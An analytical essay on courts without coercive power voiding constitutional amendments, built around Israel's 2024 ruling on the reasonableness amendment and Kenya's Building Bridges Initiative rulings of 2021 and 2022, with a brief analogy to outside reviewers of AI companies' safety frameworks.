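# Reviewing bodies without coercive power: voided constitutional amendments in Israel and Kenya, and what an AI safety reviewer could rely on

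## Why a court depends on others to carry out its rulings

In many countries, courts can void a law that conflicts with the constitution, meaning they declare that it has no legal effect. Some courts have also voided changes to the constitution itself. Israel's Supreme Court did so in January 2024, and in 2021 and 2022 three Kenyan courts stopped a package of 74 amendments that President Uhuru Kenyatta supported. None of these courts commands police or soldiers. Their rulings held anyway, but power holders have evaded or openly defied other rulings.

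A reviewing body judges whether a power holder (the government, legislature or company whose decision is under review) may do what it has decided to do. Courts do this, and boards, auditors and evaluators can too. How a reviewing body gets its decisions carried out depends partly on what it is reviewing, and constitutional amendments are an unusually hard case.

### Amendments and ordinary laws

Parliament can usually pass an ordinary law by a simple majority, and a later parliament can repeal it the same way. An amendment changes the constitution, which courts use to test ordinary laws, and most constitutions make amendments harder to pass than ordinary laws. *The landscape of constitutional amendments* gives the example of the Czech Republic, which requires a three-fifths majority in both houses.

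The classic argument for letting judges void an ordinary law comes from Alexander Hamilton (1788) in *The Federalist 78*, an essay defending the proposed US constitution. He argued that legislators are agents of the people and the constitution is the commission they act under, so any act that goes against it is void. He concluded that judges must follow the constitution when a statute conflicts with it, and that doing so puts the people, not the courts, above the legislature.

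That argument does not carry over easily to amendments. Once adopted, an amendment is part of the constitution, so there is no higher text to judge it against. Hamilton held that the existing constitution binds everyone until the people change it by "some solemn and authoritative act", and an amendment looks much like such an act. A judge who wants to void one must therefore show either that its sponsors broke the amendment procedure or that the power to amend has limits. International IDEA's *The constitutional regulation of the power of courts* notes that some courts accept only the procedural ground.

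Tommasini (2024), in *Judicial self-empowerment and unconstitutional constitutional amendments*, calls the idea of courts striking down constitutional amendments "fanciful at best" in the mid-twentieth century. The practice has since spread widely. By his initial estimate, about two-thirds of the courts that hold this power gave it to themselves, without a constitutional provision granting it.

The best-known version is the basic structure doctrine, the view that a constitution has a core which the ordinary amendment procedure cannot change. India's Supreme Court adopted it by seven judges to six in *Kesavananda Bharati* on 24 April 1973. The majority held that Parliament's power to amend did not enable it to alter the constitution's "basic structure or framework", as the court later recounted in *I.R. Coelho (Dead) by LRs. v. State of Tamil Nadu* (2007).

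In African Law Matters' *Basic Structure and Tiered Amendment Processes*, the constitutional lawyer Gautam Bhatia traces the reasoning behind the basic structure doctrine to the German jurist Dietrich Conrad. On this reasoning, a power to amend a constitution does not include a power to repeal it, and a change that replaces the constitution's identity is a repeal, whatever its sponsors call it. According to Verfassungsblog's *50 Years of Kesavananda Bharti*, the Indian judges chose the words "damage" and "destroy" rather than "change", so Parliament may still alter any provision, and even reshape the constitution's core, as long as it does not wreck that core.

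Critics object that judges invented these limits on amendment. India's constitution names no unamendable core. Each judge in the 1973 majority offered a separate list of basic features, and the court has never produced a complete one, so legislators can't be sure which amendments it will allow. Defenders answer that a leader with a large enough majority can use the amendment procedure to entrench himself, so somebody outside that majority must be able to stop him. The strength of this answer depends on how easily a majority can make amendments, which differs greatly between Israel and Kenya.

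### Israel's Basic Laws

Israel has 13 Basic Laws in place of a complete constitution. They cover subjects including the parliament, the government, the judiciary and some individual rights. The Knesset, Israel's single-chamber parliament of 120 members, passes them by the same procedure as any other law, as Cohen and Shany (2024) explain in *The HCJ Strikes Back*.

*The Frequent Changes to Israel's Basic Laws*, from the Israel Democracy Institute, puts the threshold for amending a Basic Law slightly higher, at 61 votes, a majority of all members. Some provisions do require that many. Under Section 4 of Basic Law: The Knesset, for instance, only a majority of all members can change the electoral system, a rule that would be unnecessary if every Basic Law already required 61 votes. The difference matters little in practice, because a governing coalition can usually find 61 votes. The institute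 adds that the Knesset can complete all three readings of an amendment in a single day.

The Knesset uses the power often. The institute counts six amendments in seven months of the parliament that sat in 2020, and five in eight months of the one that took office in late 2022. The United States has amended its constitution 27 times since 1789. Germany has also made frequent changes, with 67 amendments since 1949, but the institute knows of no other democracy where amendment is so easy.

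For decades it was unclear whether a Basic Law ranked above an ordinary law. The Supreme Court of Israel settled the question in *United Mizrahi Bank v. Migdal Cooperative Village* (1995), a dispute about farm debts. In 1992 the Knesset had created an office with wide authority to restructure and cancel these debts, and in 1993 it extended the scheme to more recent ones. Creditors argued that the extension violated their right to property under Basic Law: Human Dignity and Liberty, which allows a law to infringe that right only for a proper purpose and no further than necessary.

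Nine judges heard the case, and each wrote a separate opinion. Aharon Barak, the court's president, reasoned that the Knesset acts in two capacities. It passes ordinary laws as a legislature, and it passes Basic Laws, which rank above them, as a constituent assembly, a body with authority to write a constitution. He held that it had inherited this second role from the First Knesset, which Israelis had elected to draft a constitution and which never finished one. Meir Shamgar, Barak's predecessor, also ranked Basic Laws higher, but on the ground that a parliament with unlimited sovereignty can limit itself. Mishael Cheshin dissented, arguing that the authority to write a constitution belonged to the First Knesset alone and lapsed with it.

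All nine judges then upheld the debt law. The court had asserted its power to void statutes without using it, so the government had nothing to defy. By Cohen and Shany's count, the court had used that power against 23 laws or legislative provisions by January 2024.

The ruling left a gap, however, because the Knesset can amend the Basic Laws that restrain it. If a Basic Law stands in the way of an ordinary law, the same coalition can amend the Basic Law, usually by the same majority. Hamilton's argument regains some of its force here, since it is hard to see an ordinary parliamentary vote as a solemn act of the people. The amendment that the court voided in 2024 came about this way.

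### Kenya's amendment rules

Kenya adopted its present constitution in 2010, and its drafters made amendment difficult on purpose. Article 255 of the Constitution of Kenya, *Amendment of this Constitution*, lists ten protected matters:

- the supremacy of the constitution
- the territory of Kenya
- the sovereignty of the people
- the national values and principles of governance
- the Bill of Rights
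- the president's term of office
- the independence of the judiciary and of the independent commissions and offices
- the functions of Parliament
- the objects, principles and structure of devolved government, meaning government by the counties
- the amendment rules themselves

An amendment that affects any of these needs a referendum. A simple majority of those voting must approve it, and at least a fifth of registered voters must turn out in each of at least half the counties.

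There are two ways to propose an amendment. Under Article 256, *Amendment by parliamentary initiative*, a member introduces a bill in either house, and 90 days must pass between its first and second readings. Parliament must publicise the bill and facilitate public discussion of it. Two-thirds of all the members of each house must then vote for it at both the second and third readings. If the bill concerns a protected matter, the president must ask the electoral commission to hold a referendum before signing.

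Under Article 257, *Amendment by popular initiative*, citizens can also propose an amendment. The promoters must collect signatures from at least one million registered voters. The electoral commission verifies the signatures and sends the draft bill to every county assembly, which has three months to consider it. If a majority of the assemblies approve the bill, it goes to Parliament. A referendum follows if either house fails to pass the bill or if the bill concerns a protected matter.

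A popular initiative is easier to get through Parliament than a parliamentary bill, because it needs a bare majority of the members of each house instead of two-thirds, and it goes to the voters even if Parliament rejects it. A president who could organise a million signatures might well prefer this route, and Kenyatta's programme, the Building Bridges Initiative, did take the form of a popular initiative. The Kenyan judges had to decide, among other issues, whether a president may use a procedure meant for citizens.

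Article 255 also complicates the case for a basic structure doctrine. Indian judges had to work out what their constitution's core was, whereas Kenya's drafters listed what was in theirs and set a procedure for changing it. As Bhatia concedes in African Law Matters, this suggests that the drafters meant even the core to be open to amendment. (He advised the Kenyan Supreme Court as a friend of the court, in support of the lower courts that had adopted a version of the doctrine.) By 2022, twelve years after the constitution was adopted, every attempt to amend it had failed.

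### Judgment without force

A court may have excellent legal grounds for voiding an amendment and still be unable to make anyone comply. Hamilton gave the standard account of this weakness while defending the plan to let federal judges keep their posts during good behaviour, in practice for life. To reassure critics who thought such judges would be too powerful, he argued that the judiciary is by far the weakest branch. The executive commands armed force and the legislature controls public money, while the courts have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment".

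Hamilton seems to have used "will" to mean choosing a policy and being able to set it in motion. A legislature decides what it wants, while judges declare what the existing law requires. He added that a court depends on the executive even to make its judgments effective. This causes little trouble in a dispute between two citizens, because the executive has no stake in who wins and will send someone to collect the debt. But when the executive itself loses a case, the court needs the losing party to carry out the ruling.

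Hamilton concluded that the other branches could at any time overpower, awe or influence the judges, and that permanent tenure was the best protection. Tenure makes judges freer to rule against a government, but it does not make the government comply. Hamilton also admitted that judges would need "an uncommon portion of fortitude" to resist a legislature with most of the public behind it.

### Coercive power and sovereign backing

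Coercive power is the ability to compel by force or seizure, through police, soldiers or bailiffs under one's own command. Courts lack this power, but they normally have sovereign backing, which means that state law gives other people a legal duty to obey a reviewing body's ruling even though the body commands no force. Hamilton's essay relies on this backing when he calls an unconstitutional statute void, because a void statute gives nobody a legal reason to act on it. It is therefore too strong to read him as saying that courts have nothing behind them.

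A constitutional court has sovereign backing without coercive power, whereas an armed gang has only coercive power. When the Mizrahi judges sent two of the debt cases back to the district courts, they could not force the judges there to follow the new ruling, but they did not need to, because the law already bound those judges to follow it. Kenya's electoral commission is similarly bound. It does not take orders from a judge as a constable does from a superior, but it may act only within the law, and the courts decide what the law is.

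Some evidence suggests that governments take this backing seriously. In 1976 India's Parliament, under Indira Gandhi, added a clause to the constitution that barred every court from questioning an amendment on any ground. The Israeli amendment of July 2023, which the Supreme Court of Israel quoted in *Movement for Quality Government in Israel v. The Knesset* (2024), barred every court from addressing the reasonableness of decisions by the government and its ministers. (The reasonableness standard lets Israeli courts cancel an executive decision that no reasonable authority could have made.) If these governments had thought they could simply ignore rulings, they would have had less reason to change the law. This evidence is not conclusive, because they may also have changed the law to avoid the embarrassment of openly defying a court.

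But a court may have little backing from the sovereign, and it has the least when it voids a constitutional amendment. Tommasini estimates that most courts with this power gave it to themselves. When judges have done so, the losing side can argue that no law obliges anyone to obey the ruling. The problem is worse in Israel because the Knesset can rewrite the Basic Laws that give the court its authority.

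Many companies that develop advanced AI publish a safety framework, a document listing the risks the company tests for and what it will do when they appear. The company can rewrite this framework, much as a Knesset majority can rewrite a Basic Law, and it needs nothing like Kenya's referendum to do so. Suppose an outside board or auditor has to judge whether a particular rewrite is acceptable. Like a court, it has no police. But there may also be no law requiring anyone, inside the company or out, to act on its verdict. The reviewer would then have to find out which of the other things that make governments obey courts, if any, could work for it.

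## The Israeli ruling on the reasonableness amendment, January 2024

The amendment that Israel's Supreme Court voided in January 2024 began as part of a larger plan. In January 2023 Yariv Levin, the justice minister in a new government led by Benjamin Netanyahu, proposed to change how Israel selects its judges, limit the courts' power over legislation, alter the work of the government's legal advisers and abolish the reasonableness standard. Mass protests followed, and on 27 March Netanyahu suspended the plan so that he could negotiate with the opposition. The talks produced no agreement, and in June the coalition brought back the reasonableness proposal separately.

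The Knesset passed the reasonableness amendment to Israel's constitutional law on 24 July 2023 by 64 votes to none. The opposition, which had lost the first reading by 64 to 56, boycotted the final vote.

### What the amendment took from the courts

The ban on reviewing reasonableness became section 15(d1) of Basic Law: The Judiciary. It covered "any decision" by the government, the prime minister or a minister, including appointments and decisions not to use a power. Courts could still cancel a minister's decision on other grounds, such as excess of power, discrimination or irrelevant considerations. They could still review the reasonableness of decisions by officials below ministerial rank, but Gur Blay, the legal adviser to the Knesset committee that prepared the amendment, pointed out that this gave ministers a reason to make those decisions themselves.

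The reasonableness standard came from English law, where the *Wednesbury* judgment of 1948 reserved it for extreme cases, such as dismissing someone because of the colour of her hair. Israeli courts at first used it in much the same way. In *Dapei Zahav v. Broadcasting Authority* (1980) the Supreme Court adopted a broader version, which also covers a decision made in good faith and on relevant grounds if the authority gave any of those grounds far too much or too little weight. Critics, including some of the court's justices, complained that this let judges replace a minister's judgment with their own. According to Esther Hayut, the court's president, who wrote the lead opinion in the 2024 ruling, even these critics had wanted to narrow the standard, not abolish it.

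The court had used the standard against ministerial appointments, among other decisions. On 18 January 2023, in *Scheinfeld v. Knesset*, it ruled against Netanyahu's decision to make Aryeh Deri a minister. Deri, a party leader, had recently been convicted of tax offences, and Netanyahu dismissed him within days. Cohen and Shany write that the court had also used the standard to limit caretaker governments' power to win votes by introducing free health services or subsidies during an election campaign.

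Such rulings were fairly rare. Gil Limon, the deputy attorney general, told the Knesset committee that the standard had its main effect earlier, while ministers were still preparing their decisions. A minister who may have to defend a decision in court needs reasons for it, and the lawyers in his ministry can insist on hearing them. If the minister knows that no judge will ask for reasons, the lawyers lose much of their influence. This was one reason the amendment mattered more than the number of cancelled decisions would suggest.

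Verfassungsblog's *Did the Israeli Supreme Court Kill the Constitutional Coup?* connects the wording of section 15(d1) to two disputes. Levin was refusing to convene the committee that appoints judges, and the words about decisions not to use a power would have protected his refusal from petitions. The words about appointments would have made it easier to dismiss the attorney general, Gali Baharav-Miara, who opposed the government's plan. The article is an opponent's account of the coalition's motives. Rothman, the committee's chairman, defended the amendment by arguing that balancing competing values is a job for elected politicians.

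### The votes

Civil society groups, individuals and the Israel Bar Association filed eight petitions against the amendment. Baharav-Miara's office would normally defend the government, but she supported the petitioners, so the government hired separate counsel. On 12 September 2023 all 15 justices heard the case together, which had never happened before.

The justices had to decide whether the court could review the content of a Basic Law and, if so, whether this amendment was bad enough to void. In the judgment of 1 January 2024, 12 of the 15 held that the court may review Basic Laws in exceptional cases. The court voted eight to seven to void the amendment. The table is based on Sharon (2024), *Translation of official abstract of Movement for Quality Government v. Knesset*.

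| Justices | May the court review a Basic Law? | Should it void this amendment? |
|---|---|---|
| Hayut, Vogelman, Amit, Barak-Erez, Baron, Grosskopf, Kabub, Ronen | Yes, in extreme cases | Yes |
| Stein, Wilner, Canfy-Steinitz | Yes, in extreme cases | No, because a narrow reading makes it acceptable |
| Kasher | Yes, in extreme cases | No, because the harm is not grave enough |
| Elron | Possibly, as a last resort to protect basic individual rights | No, and the challenge came too early |
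| Sohlberg, Mintz | No | No |

### Hayut's argument

Hayut started from *Hasson v. Knesset* (2021), in which the court upheld a Basic Law defining Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. Nine of the eleven justices agreed that the Knesset may not use a Basic Law to deny Israel's core character as a Jewish and democratic state. Hayut argued that the people gave the Knesset a limited power to write a constitution. She inferred the limit from the Declaration of Independence, the existing Basic Laws, ordinary legislation and the court's past rulings, all of which treat Israel as both Jewish and democratic.

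Hayut acknowledged that the existence of this limit does not by itself entitle judges to enforce it. The French constitution forbids any amendment to the republican form of government, yet France's Constitutional Council has held that it has no power to review amendments. Hayut therefore had to explain why Israel's limit, unlike France's, required judges to enforce it.

Hayut based her argument on the way Israel makes its constitution. The Knesset's research centre had compared 22 Western democracies and found that all had a special procedure for amendments. By a count Hayut cited, Israel had made 139 changes to its Basic Laws between 1958 and January 2023, and the yearly rate had doubled in the last eight years. About 62 per cent of the changes concerned the Basic Laws on the Knesset and the government, so politicians had mostly been changing the rules that applied to themselves. The Knesset's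 lawyers answered that voters could punish a parliament that damaged democracy. Hayut replied that voters might have to wait four years, and that in the meantime the same majority could change most of the election rules.

Hayut next had to show that the court was the right body to enforce the limit. Basic Law: The Judiciary lets the Supreme Court grant relief "for the sake of justice" and issue orders to all state authorities, and she argued that no other independent body in Israel could do the job. The government objected that a court which draws its powers from a Basic Law cannot judge another Basic Law of the same rank. Hayut admitted that this was a real theoretical problem. She answered that if the Knesset exceeds its authority, no valid Basic Law comes into existence, so the court is not judging a law of equal rank. But somebody must first decide that the Knesset exceeded its authority,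 and the two sides disagreed about whether a court could make that decision.

The court still had to decide how much harm the amendment must do to justify intervention. Several civil rights groups wanted the court to step in whenever a Basic Law did disproportionate harm to a core principle. The Knesset's legal adviser wanted it to act only if a Basic Law turned Israel into a dictatorship. Hayut set the threshold between the two, at harm so severe that it "shakes the building blocks" of the unfinished constitution.

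She then argued that section 15(d1) did harm of this kind because Israel has so few other checks on its government. She cited a study of 66 free countries that looked for five restraints on a political majority: a second chamber of parliament, a separately elected president, a federal structure, regional elections, and membership of bodies such as the European Union or a regional human rights court. Israel was the only country with none of them. Its courts therefore had to provide checks that several institutions share elsewhere, and the amendment removed an important part of court review for the most powerful officials in the country. Ministers would still have a legal duty to act reasonably, but nobody could enforce it. In Hayut's view, this severely damaged the separation of powers and the rule of law.

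Hayut's argument depends heavily on circumstances that the Knesset could change. She wrote that if Israel adopted a demanding procedure for making and amending Basic Laws, the court should reconsider whether to review laws made that way. Justice Grosskopf went further. He held that a bare majority cannot depart significantly from the existing constitutional order, and that such a change needs broad agreement.

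The government's lawyers also argued that a judgment would not stop a Knesset that really intended to destroy democracy, so the power to void Basic Laws would be useless in the very cases that were supposed to justify it. Hayut answered that democracies can decline in stages, and that a court may be able to halt the process before the system collapses. This seems right, because a government in the early stages has more reason to avoid an open break with the courts. But the answer works only if the court acts while the government is still inclined to obey, which means acting against measures that look less than catastrophic. Several dissenters thought the court had done this.

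### The seven dissenters

Justices Sohlberg and Mintz denied that the court had any authority over Basic Laws. Sohlberg pointed out that the justices in the majority disagreed about where this authority came from. Some relied on the Declaration of Independence, some on Basic Law: The Judiciary, and Hayut on the constitutional system as a whole. He doubted that judges could void a Basic Law when the source of their authority was so uncertain, let alone by one vote. He added that the Knesset denied the court could even decide whether it had this power, and that no legal method can settle such a conflict between two branches of the state.

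Mintz argued that a court must observe the limits of its own authority as strictly as it enforces everyone else's. He also accused the court of an institutional conflict of interest, since it was ruling on a law about its own powers. Justice Ronen, in the majority, had made the same charge against the Knesset. The coalition controlled both the Knesset and the government, and it had used the Knesset to free the government from review. Both charges are fair. Israel had no third body to decide the matter, so either the Knesset or the court would have the last word on a question that affected its own power.

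Sohlberg's point about the missing source is hard to answer on purely legal grounds. The text never mentions the court's authority over the constitution, so the court cannot use it to prove that authority, nor can the Knesset use it to prove that its own power is unlimited. The court's authority here depends largely on whether officials and other judges accept it, so obedience mattered more than in an ordinary case.

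Justices Stein, Wilner and Canfy-Steinitz accepted that the court could review Basic Laws but thought a narrow reading could save this one. On that reading, the amendment abolished only the broader test from 1980, which asks whether a minister gave each consideration its proper weight. Courts could still cancel an arbitrary or absurd decision, as they had done before 1980. Wilner relied on the court's long-standing rule that courts should prefer a reading that keeps a law valid to one that voids it. She added that critics had been calling for a return to the older test for years, and nobody had called them enemies of democracy. Canfy-Steinitz expected the practical effect to be small, because courts could reach most of the same results through other grounds of review.

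The majority answered that the text contained no such limit. The committee had heard several proposals to exempt extreme cases, and Rothman had rejected them because he saw no way to draw a line between extreme and ordinary unreasonableness. The narrow reading was the one most likely to save the government's amendment, and counsel for the Knesset defended it in court, but the government and Rothman both opposed it. The government helped to defeat that reading by telling the justices in writing that the amendment ruled out review even of utterly irrational decisions.

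This is a reason to doubt that a narrow reading would have been an easy compromise. It would have left the amendment standing, which is usually less provocative than voiding it. But a minister could later have accused a court that cancelled an absurd decision of ignoring the amendment, and quoted the amendment's sponsor in support.

Justice Kasher did not decide whether the narrow reading was possible. He agreed with Hayut about the court's authority and accepted that the amendment damaged the separation of powers and the rule of law. In his view, though, not every shift of power from judges to ministers destroys a democracy's core. Review of the government would be weaker but would still work, so the case did not reach the very high threshold the court had set in *Hasson*. Mintz suggested that if 15 judges split almost evenly on whether democracy had suffered a mortal blow, it probably had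 not.

Justice Elron thought the challenge was premature because no court had yet applied the amendment or settled what it meant. He also feared that voiding it while the country was at war might do far more harm than leaving it in place.

### What officials said about obeying

For months before the ruling, Israelis had debated whether the government would accept it. Before the September hearing, SpyTalk's *Netanyahu Says He May Ignore High Court* reported that Netanyahu had said he might ignore the court. Itamar Ben-Gvir, the national security minister, said a ruling against the amendment would be "an attempted coup".

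If the government had refused to obey, the heads of the police and the security services would have had to choose whose instructions to follow. Some of them spoke about this in advance. David Barnea, the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, met his staff on the day of the Knesset vote. All Israel News reported, citing people who attended, that he said he would be "on the right side" in a constitutional crisis, but that the time had not come.

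The following month, Kobi Shabtai, the police commissioner, was asked what the police would do if two branches of government disputed each other's authority. He said that they would follow only the law for as long as he was in command, The Jerusalem Post reported. Middle East Eye's *Israel: Police to follow 'the law'* described him as the first security official to suggest in public that he would take the court's side. Ben-Gvir, the minister responsible for the police, replied at once, and JNS quotes him as saying that whoever the people elect "should dictate policy and everyone should act on it".

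Neither Barnea nor Shabtai promised to obey the court. Barnea did not say which side was the right one. Shabtai promised to follow the law, but in a dispute over whether the court could void a Basic Law, each side would have claimed that the law supported it. He was also due to leave his post in January 2024, the month of the ruling. Still, when asked about a conflict between branches of government, he pointedly did not say that he would take orders from his minister. Ben-Gvir's quick reply suggests that he understood the remark as a refusal.

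Other officials avoided saying whether they would side with the court if the government defied it. In September, members of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission asked their director-general, Moshe Edri, to declare that he would, and urged him to "choose the kingdom over the king". He had not answered by 17 September, according to The Jerusalem Post.

These statements could have influenced the government even though nobody had to act on them. A minister who plans to defy a court needs to know whether police officers and civil servants will carry out his orders, and after August 2023 Netanyahu's ministers had some reason for doubt. There is no direct evidence that this changed their plans. The war began before the court ruled, and it changed the position of everyone involved.

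### The war and the date of the ruling

On 6 October 2023, Lurie-Pardes (2023) asked in *Understanding the legal drama in Israel* whether the Supreme Court would prevent a constitutional crisis. Hamas attacked Israel the next morning. Opponents of the government had planned a fortieth Saturday of mass demonstrations for that day.

Within five days Benny Gantz brought his centrist party into an emergency government with Netanyahu. Under their agreement, the government would pass no law unless both men consented. According to Verfassungsblog, many Israelis took this to mean that the judicial plan would not go ahead. But the reasonableness amendment was already in force. A justice had refused in July to suspend it while the case was pending, and the new agreement did not repeal it.

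The court could not wait for the war to end because Hayut and Justice Baron had retired, and Israeli law gives retired judges only a limited time to finish their cases. Their time ran out in mid-January 2024. Both voted to void the amendment. Without them, the court would have upheld it seven to six, so a delay of about two weeks would have reversed the result.

Globes' *High Court strikes down reasonableness amendment* reported that Levin condemned the decision to publish the ruling during the war, saying it went against "the spirit of unity" that soldiers at the front needed. In the statement Globes quotes, he attacked the timing but did not threaten to disobey the ruling. Hayut answered such criticism by saying that the court had to do its duty, especially on a matter that touched Israel's identity as a democracy.

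### What happened after the ruling

The ruling was self-executing, meaning that it took effect without any action by the government, which had lost the case. Section 15(d1) had instructed judges not to hear arguments about whether a minister's decision was reasonable. Once it was void, judges could hear those arguments again, and petitions that made them were already waiting. In the Deri case a year earlier, Netanyahu had to dismiss a political ally to comply.

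A minister could have defied the 2024 ruling only in a later case, over a particular appointment or policy. A court would first have had to rule against his decision because it was unreasonable, and he would then have had to refuse to reverse it, on the ground that section 15(d1) was still the law. By then he would have been defending that decision as well as the amendment.

The court continued to review ministers' decisions after the ruling. Kandelshtein-Haina's (2026) Hebrew survey of the most important public-law rulings of 2025 includes *Boaron v. Attorney General*, decided that November. The case concerned whether the justice minister could choose the person to supervise an investigation into the army's chief legal officer. The question was how far the minister's authority extended. Courts could have examined that even under the amendment, so the case is not an example of the reasonableness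 standard in use.

The cabinet's decision in March 2025 to dismiss Ronen Bar, the head of the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, is closer to what the amendment's opponents had feared. Lawfare warned at the time that his removal could help set off a serious constitutional crisis. The amendment, section 15(d1), expressly covered appointments and would have barred courts from reviewing whether such a decision was reasonable. With the amendment void, challengers could again argue that the dismissal was unreasonable, alongside other grounds such as a conflict of interest.

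The government may also have looked for ways around the courts. In 2024 the Israel Democracy Institute's *Netanyahu and His Ministers Have Driven Israel to the Verge* argued that ministers had stopped trying to amend Basic Laws and were creating "facts on the ground" instead. It complained that they were systematically ignoring the attorney general, although nine justices had recently ruled unanimously that her interpretation of the law binds the executive. If this is accurate, the government was accepting the ruling on the amendment while evading the court's authority elsewhere. The institute firmly opposed the judicial plan, so its description of the government's motives calls for some caution.

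### How much the case says about obedience

The ruling stood, but it barely tested the government's willingness to obey. The war would have made a fight with the court politically damaging for any cabinet that was asking the country to unite. Cohen and Shany, writing ten days after the judgment, expected it to have few immediate political effects because the public was focused on Gaza. The emergency agreement also gave Gantz a veto over new legislation, so the coalition could not pass the amendment again in a different form without his consent.

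The war also worked against the court by interrupting the weekly demonstrations, which had been the most visible sign that many Israelis would resist an attack on the judges. A government that wanted to defy the court in January 2024 would have faced fewer protesters than in September 2023. It is hard to say whether the war helped the court more than it hurt it, but it clearly made the case a poor guide to how the same government would have behaved in peacetime.

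Because of the deadline, the ruling's favourable timing was mostly luck. Under the retirement rule, the justices had to decide by mid-January or let a differently composed bench uphold the amendment. They therefore had little room to wait, as a court worried about obedience might, until the government was weak or distracted.

The government's conduct during the case is somewhat better evidence. It denied that the court had any power over Basic Laws, yet it sent lawyers to argue the point for a full day in September and filed a further written brief on 16 October, nine days after the attack. According to Hayut, it even agreed that the court should settle the question of principle. A government that had already decided to ignore the result would have had less reason to do this, although it may simply have hoped to win, and one more vote would have been enough.

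Two days later the court also postponed an amendment that made it harder to remove a prime minister from office, relying on an older doctrine against abuse of the power to make Basic Laws. The coalition later changed how Israel selects its judges. The first open refusal to obey the court came in 2026, in a dispute over the broadcasting regulator.

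## The Kenyan rulings on the Building Bridges amendments, 2021 to 2022

The Building Bridges Initiative (BBI) grew out of Kenya's disputed 2017 presidential election. The Supreme Court annulled the result of the 8 August vote after allegations of fraud. Raila Odinga, the main opposition candidate, boycotted the repeat vote in October, leaving President Uhuru Kenyatta to win. Katiba Institute's *BBI Consolidated Judgment*, the text of the first court ruling on the amendments, opens with this history.

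In March 2018 the two rivals appeared together at Harambee House, the president's office in Nairobi. Shahidi News reported that the reconciliation, which Kenyans call "the handshake", shocked the country. Kenyatta then appointed a taskforce to recommend ways of building lasting unity. In January 2020 he also made its members a steering committee to consult the public and propose any legal or constitutional changes the recommendations required. The committee's report became the Constitution of Kenya (Amendment) Bill, 2020, according to the High Court of Kenya's *Ndii & others v Attorney General & others* (2021).

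### What the bill would have changed

The bill contained 74 amendments. One would have created the post of prime minister and moved Kenya from a presidential system towards a mixed one. An editors' note to Gautam Bhatia's article in African Law Matters mentions speculation that Kenyatta might seek the new post after his presidency. Another amendment would have added a judicial ombudsman appointed by the president.

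The bill would also have raised the number of parliamentary constituencies from 290 to 360 and allocated the 70 new seats to particular counties. Under the constitution, constituencies are drawn by the Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission (IEBC), which also runs elections and referendums. According to The Standard (2021), two appeal judges later pointed out that the bill's backers had not consulted the IEBC about the increase.

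The amendments' backers mainly argued that Kenya needed them to prevent election violence. An opinion piece in The Standard, *High Court judges ignored key issues in ruling on BBI*, criticized the judges for not weighing this purpose. The purpose was serious, and a prime minister's post could plausibly have helped by giving the losers of a presidential race another office to bargain over. Even Daniel Musinga, the president of the Court of Appeal, called Kenyatta's intentions "noble" while ruling against him, according to The Standard's *Live blog*.

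The attorney general, who defended the bill in court, also argued that judges had no need to step in first, because opponents could try to persuade Parliament and the voters to reject the amendments. The High Court answered that political persuasion is not a way to settle a legal dispute, and that people may go to court over a threatened breach of the constitution before it happens.

### The orders before judgment

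Kenyatta's side used the popular initiative, the amendment route that begins with a million citizens' signatures. The official promoters were Dennis Waweru and Junet Mohamed, but The Elephant's *The Law Is Clear, Power Belongs to the People* (2021) recounts opponents' argument that Kenyatta and Odinga were really behind the bill. The IEBC verified the signatures and sent the bill to the county assemblies. By 1 March 2021, more than 40 of the 47 assemblies had approved it, and Parliament had begun work on it.

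The economist David Ndii and other opponents had meanwhile filed eight petitions. On 8 February 2021 the High Court barred the IEBC from holding a referendum on the bill or otherwise advancing it until the court decided the case. The judges refused to stop the county assemblies or Parliament, because they could not assume that elected bodies would break the constitution.

In March some of the petitioners pointed out a gap in this order. No law set out how the president should decide whether a bill affected one of the ten protected matters and so needed a referendum. If Kenyatta decided that the bill affected none of them, he might sign it without a referendum. Judges might then be unable to review the amendments, because Article 2(3) bars courts from hearing challenges to the validity of the constitution. One petitioner added that Kenyatta, who was refusing at the time to appoint certain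 judges, had a well-documented record of disobeying court orders.

The petitioners in *Ndii & others v Attorney General & others* (2021) asked the High Court of Kenya to bar the speakers of both houses from sending President Kenyatta the bill. On 26 March, the judges instead ordered that if he signed it, his assent would not take effect until they had decided the case. They reasoned that the government would lose only time by waiting, whereas an irreversible amendment could make their judgment useless. The order gave Kenyatta nothing to disobey, since it left him free to sign and only suspended the legal effect of his signature.

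### How the judges voted

Nineteen judges in three courts heard the case, according to The Elephant's *The Kenyan Supreme Court's BBI Judgment Part I* (2022). The table combines the High Court's summary of its ruling, the Court of Appeal's final orders as printed in Nation's *BBI*, and Zilojo's (2022) list of the Supreme Court's holdings.

| Question | High Court, 13 May 2021 | Court of Appeal, 20 August 2021 | Supreme Court, 31 March 2022 |
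|---|---|---|---|
| Does the basic structure doctrine apply in Kenya? | Yes, 5–0 | Yes, 6–1 | No, 6–1 |
| May a president start a popular initiative? | No, 5–0 | No, 7–0 | No, 6–1 |
| Was there enough public participation? | No, 5–0 | No separate order | Yes for the bill in general, 4–3; no for the new constituencies, 7–0 |
| Can anyone bring a civil case against a sitting president? | Yes, over unconstitutional acts, 5–0 | Yes, over unconstitutional acts, 6–1 | No, over anything done or not done under the constitution, 7–0 |
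| Did the IEBC have enough members to verify the signatures? | No, 5–0 | No, 6–1 | Yes, 6–1 |
| Is the bill unconstitutional? | Yes, 5–0 | Yes, 7–0 | Yes, 5–2 |

Across the three courts, 12 of the 19 judges accepted some form of the basic structure doctrine, but the Supreme Court rejected it. On the recorded votes, 18 of the 19 agreed that a president may not start a popular initiative, and the Supreme Court upheld that conclusion.

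### The High Court, May 2021

The five High Court judges took turns reading their judgment aloud for five and a half hours, according to Nation's *Blow for Uhuru, Raila as judges declare BBI push null and void*. They began with Kenya's history. The independence constitution of 1963 had placed checks on the president, but politicians amended it repeatedly, and by the end of 1980 the country was in effect an authoritarian state. The judges concluded that Kenyans had written the 2010 constitution, after long public debate, partly to prevent this from happening again.

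They then ranked the powers to change the constitution. Parliament has a limited power of amendment. Voters have a larger one, which they use through public participation and a referendum, but even this cannot alter the constitution's basic structure. Only the people acting as they do when they found a state can do that, and the court held that they must go through four steps:

- civic education, so that citizens understand the choices
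- public participation, in which citizens contribute ideas and opinions
- debate in a constituent assembly, which voters elect for this purpose
- a referendum

The court thus required much more than the constitution's text does. Article 255 does not mention a constituent assembly. The judges admitted that no clause expressly makes any article unamendable. They inferred the limit from the document's history and structure, and declined to list every clause it protects.

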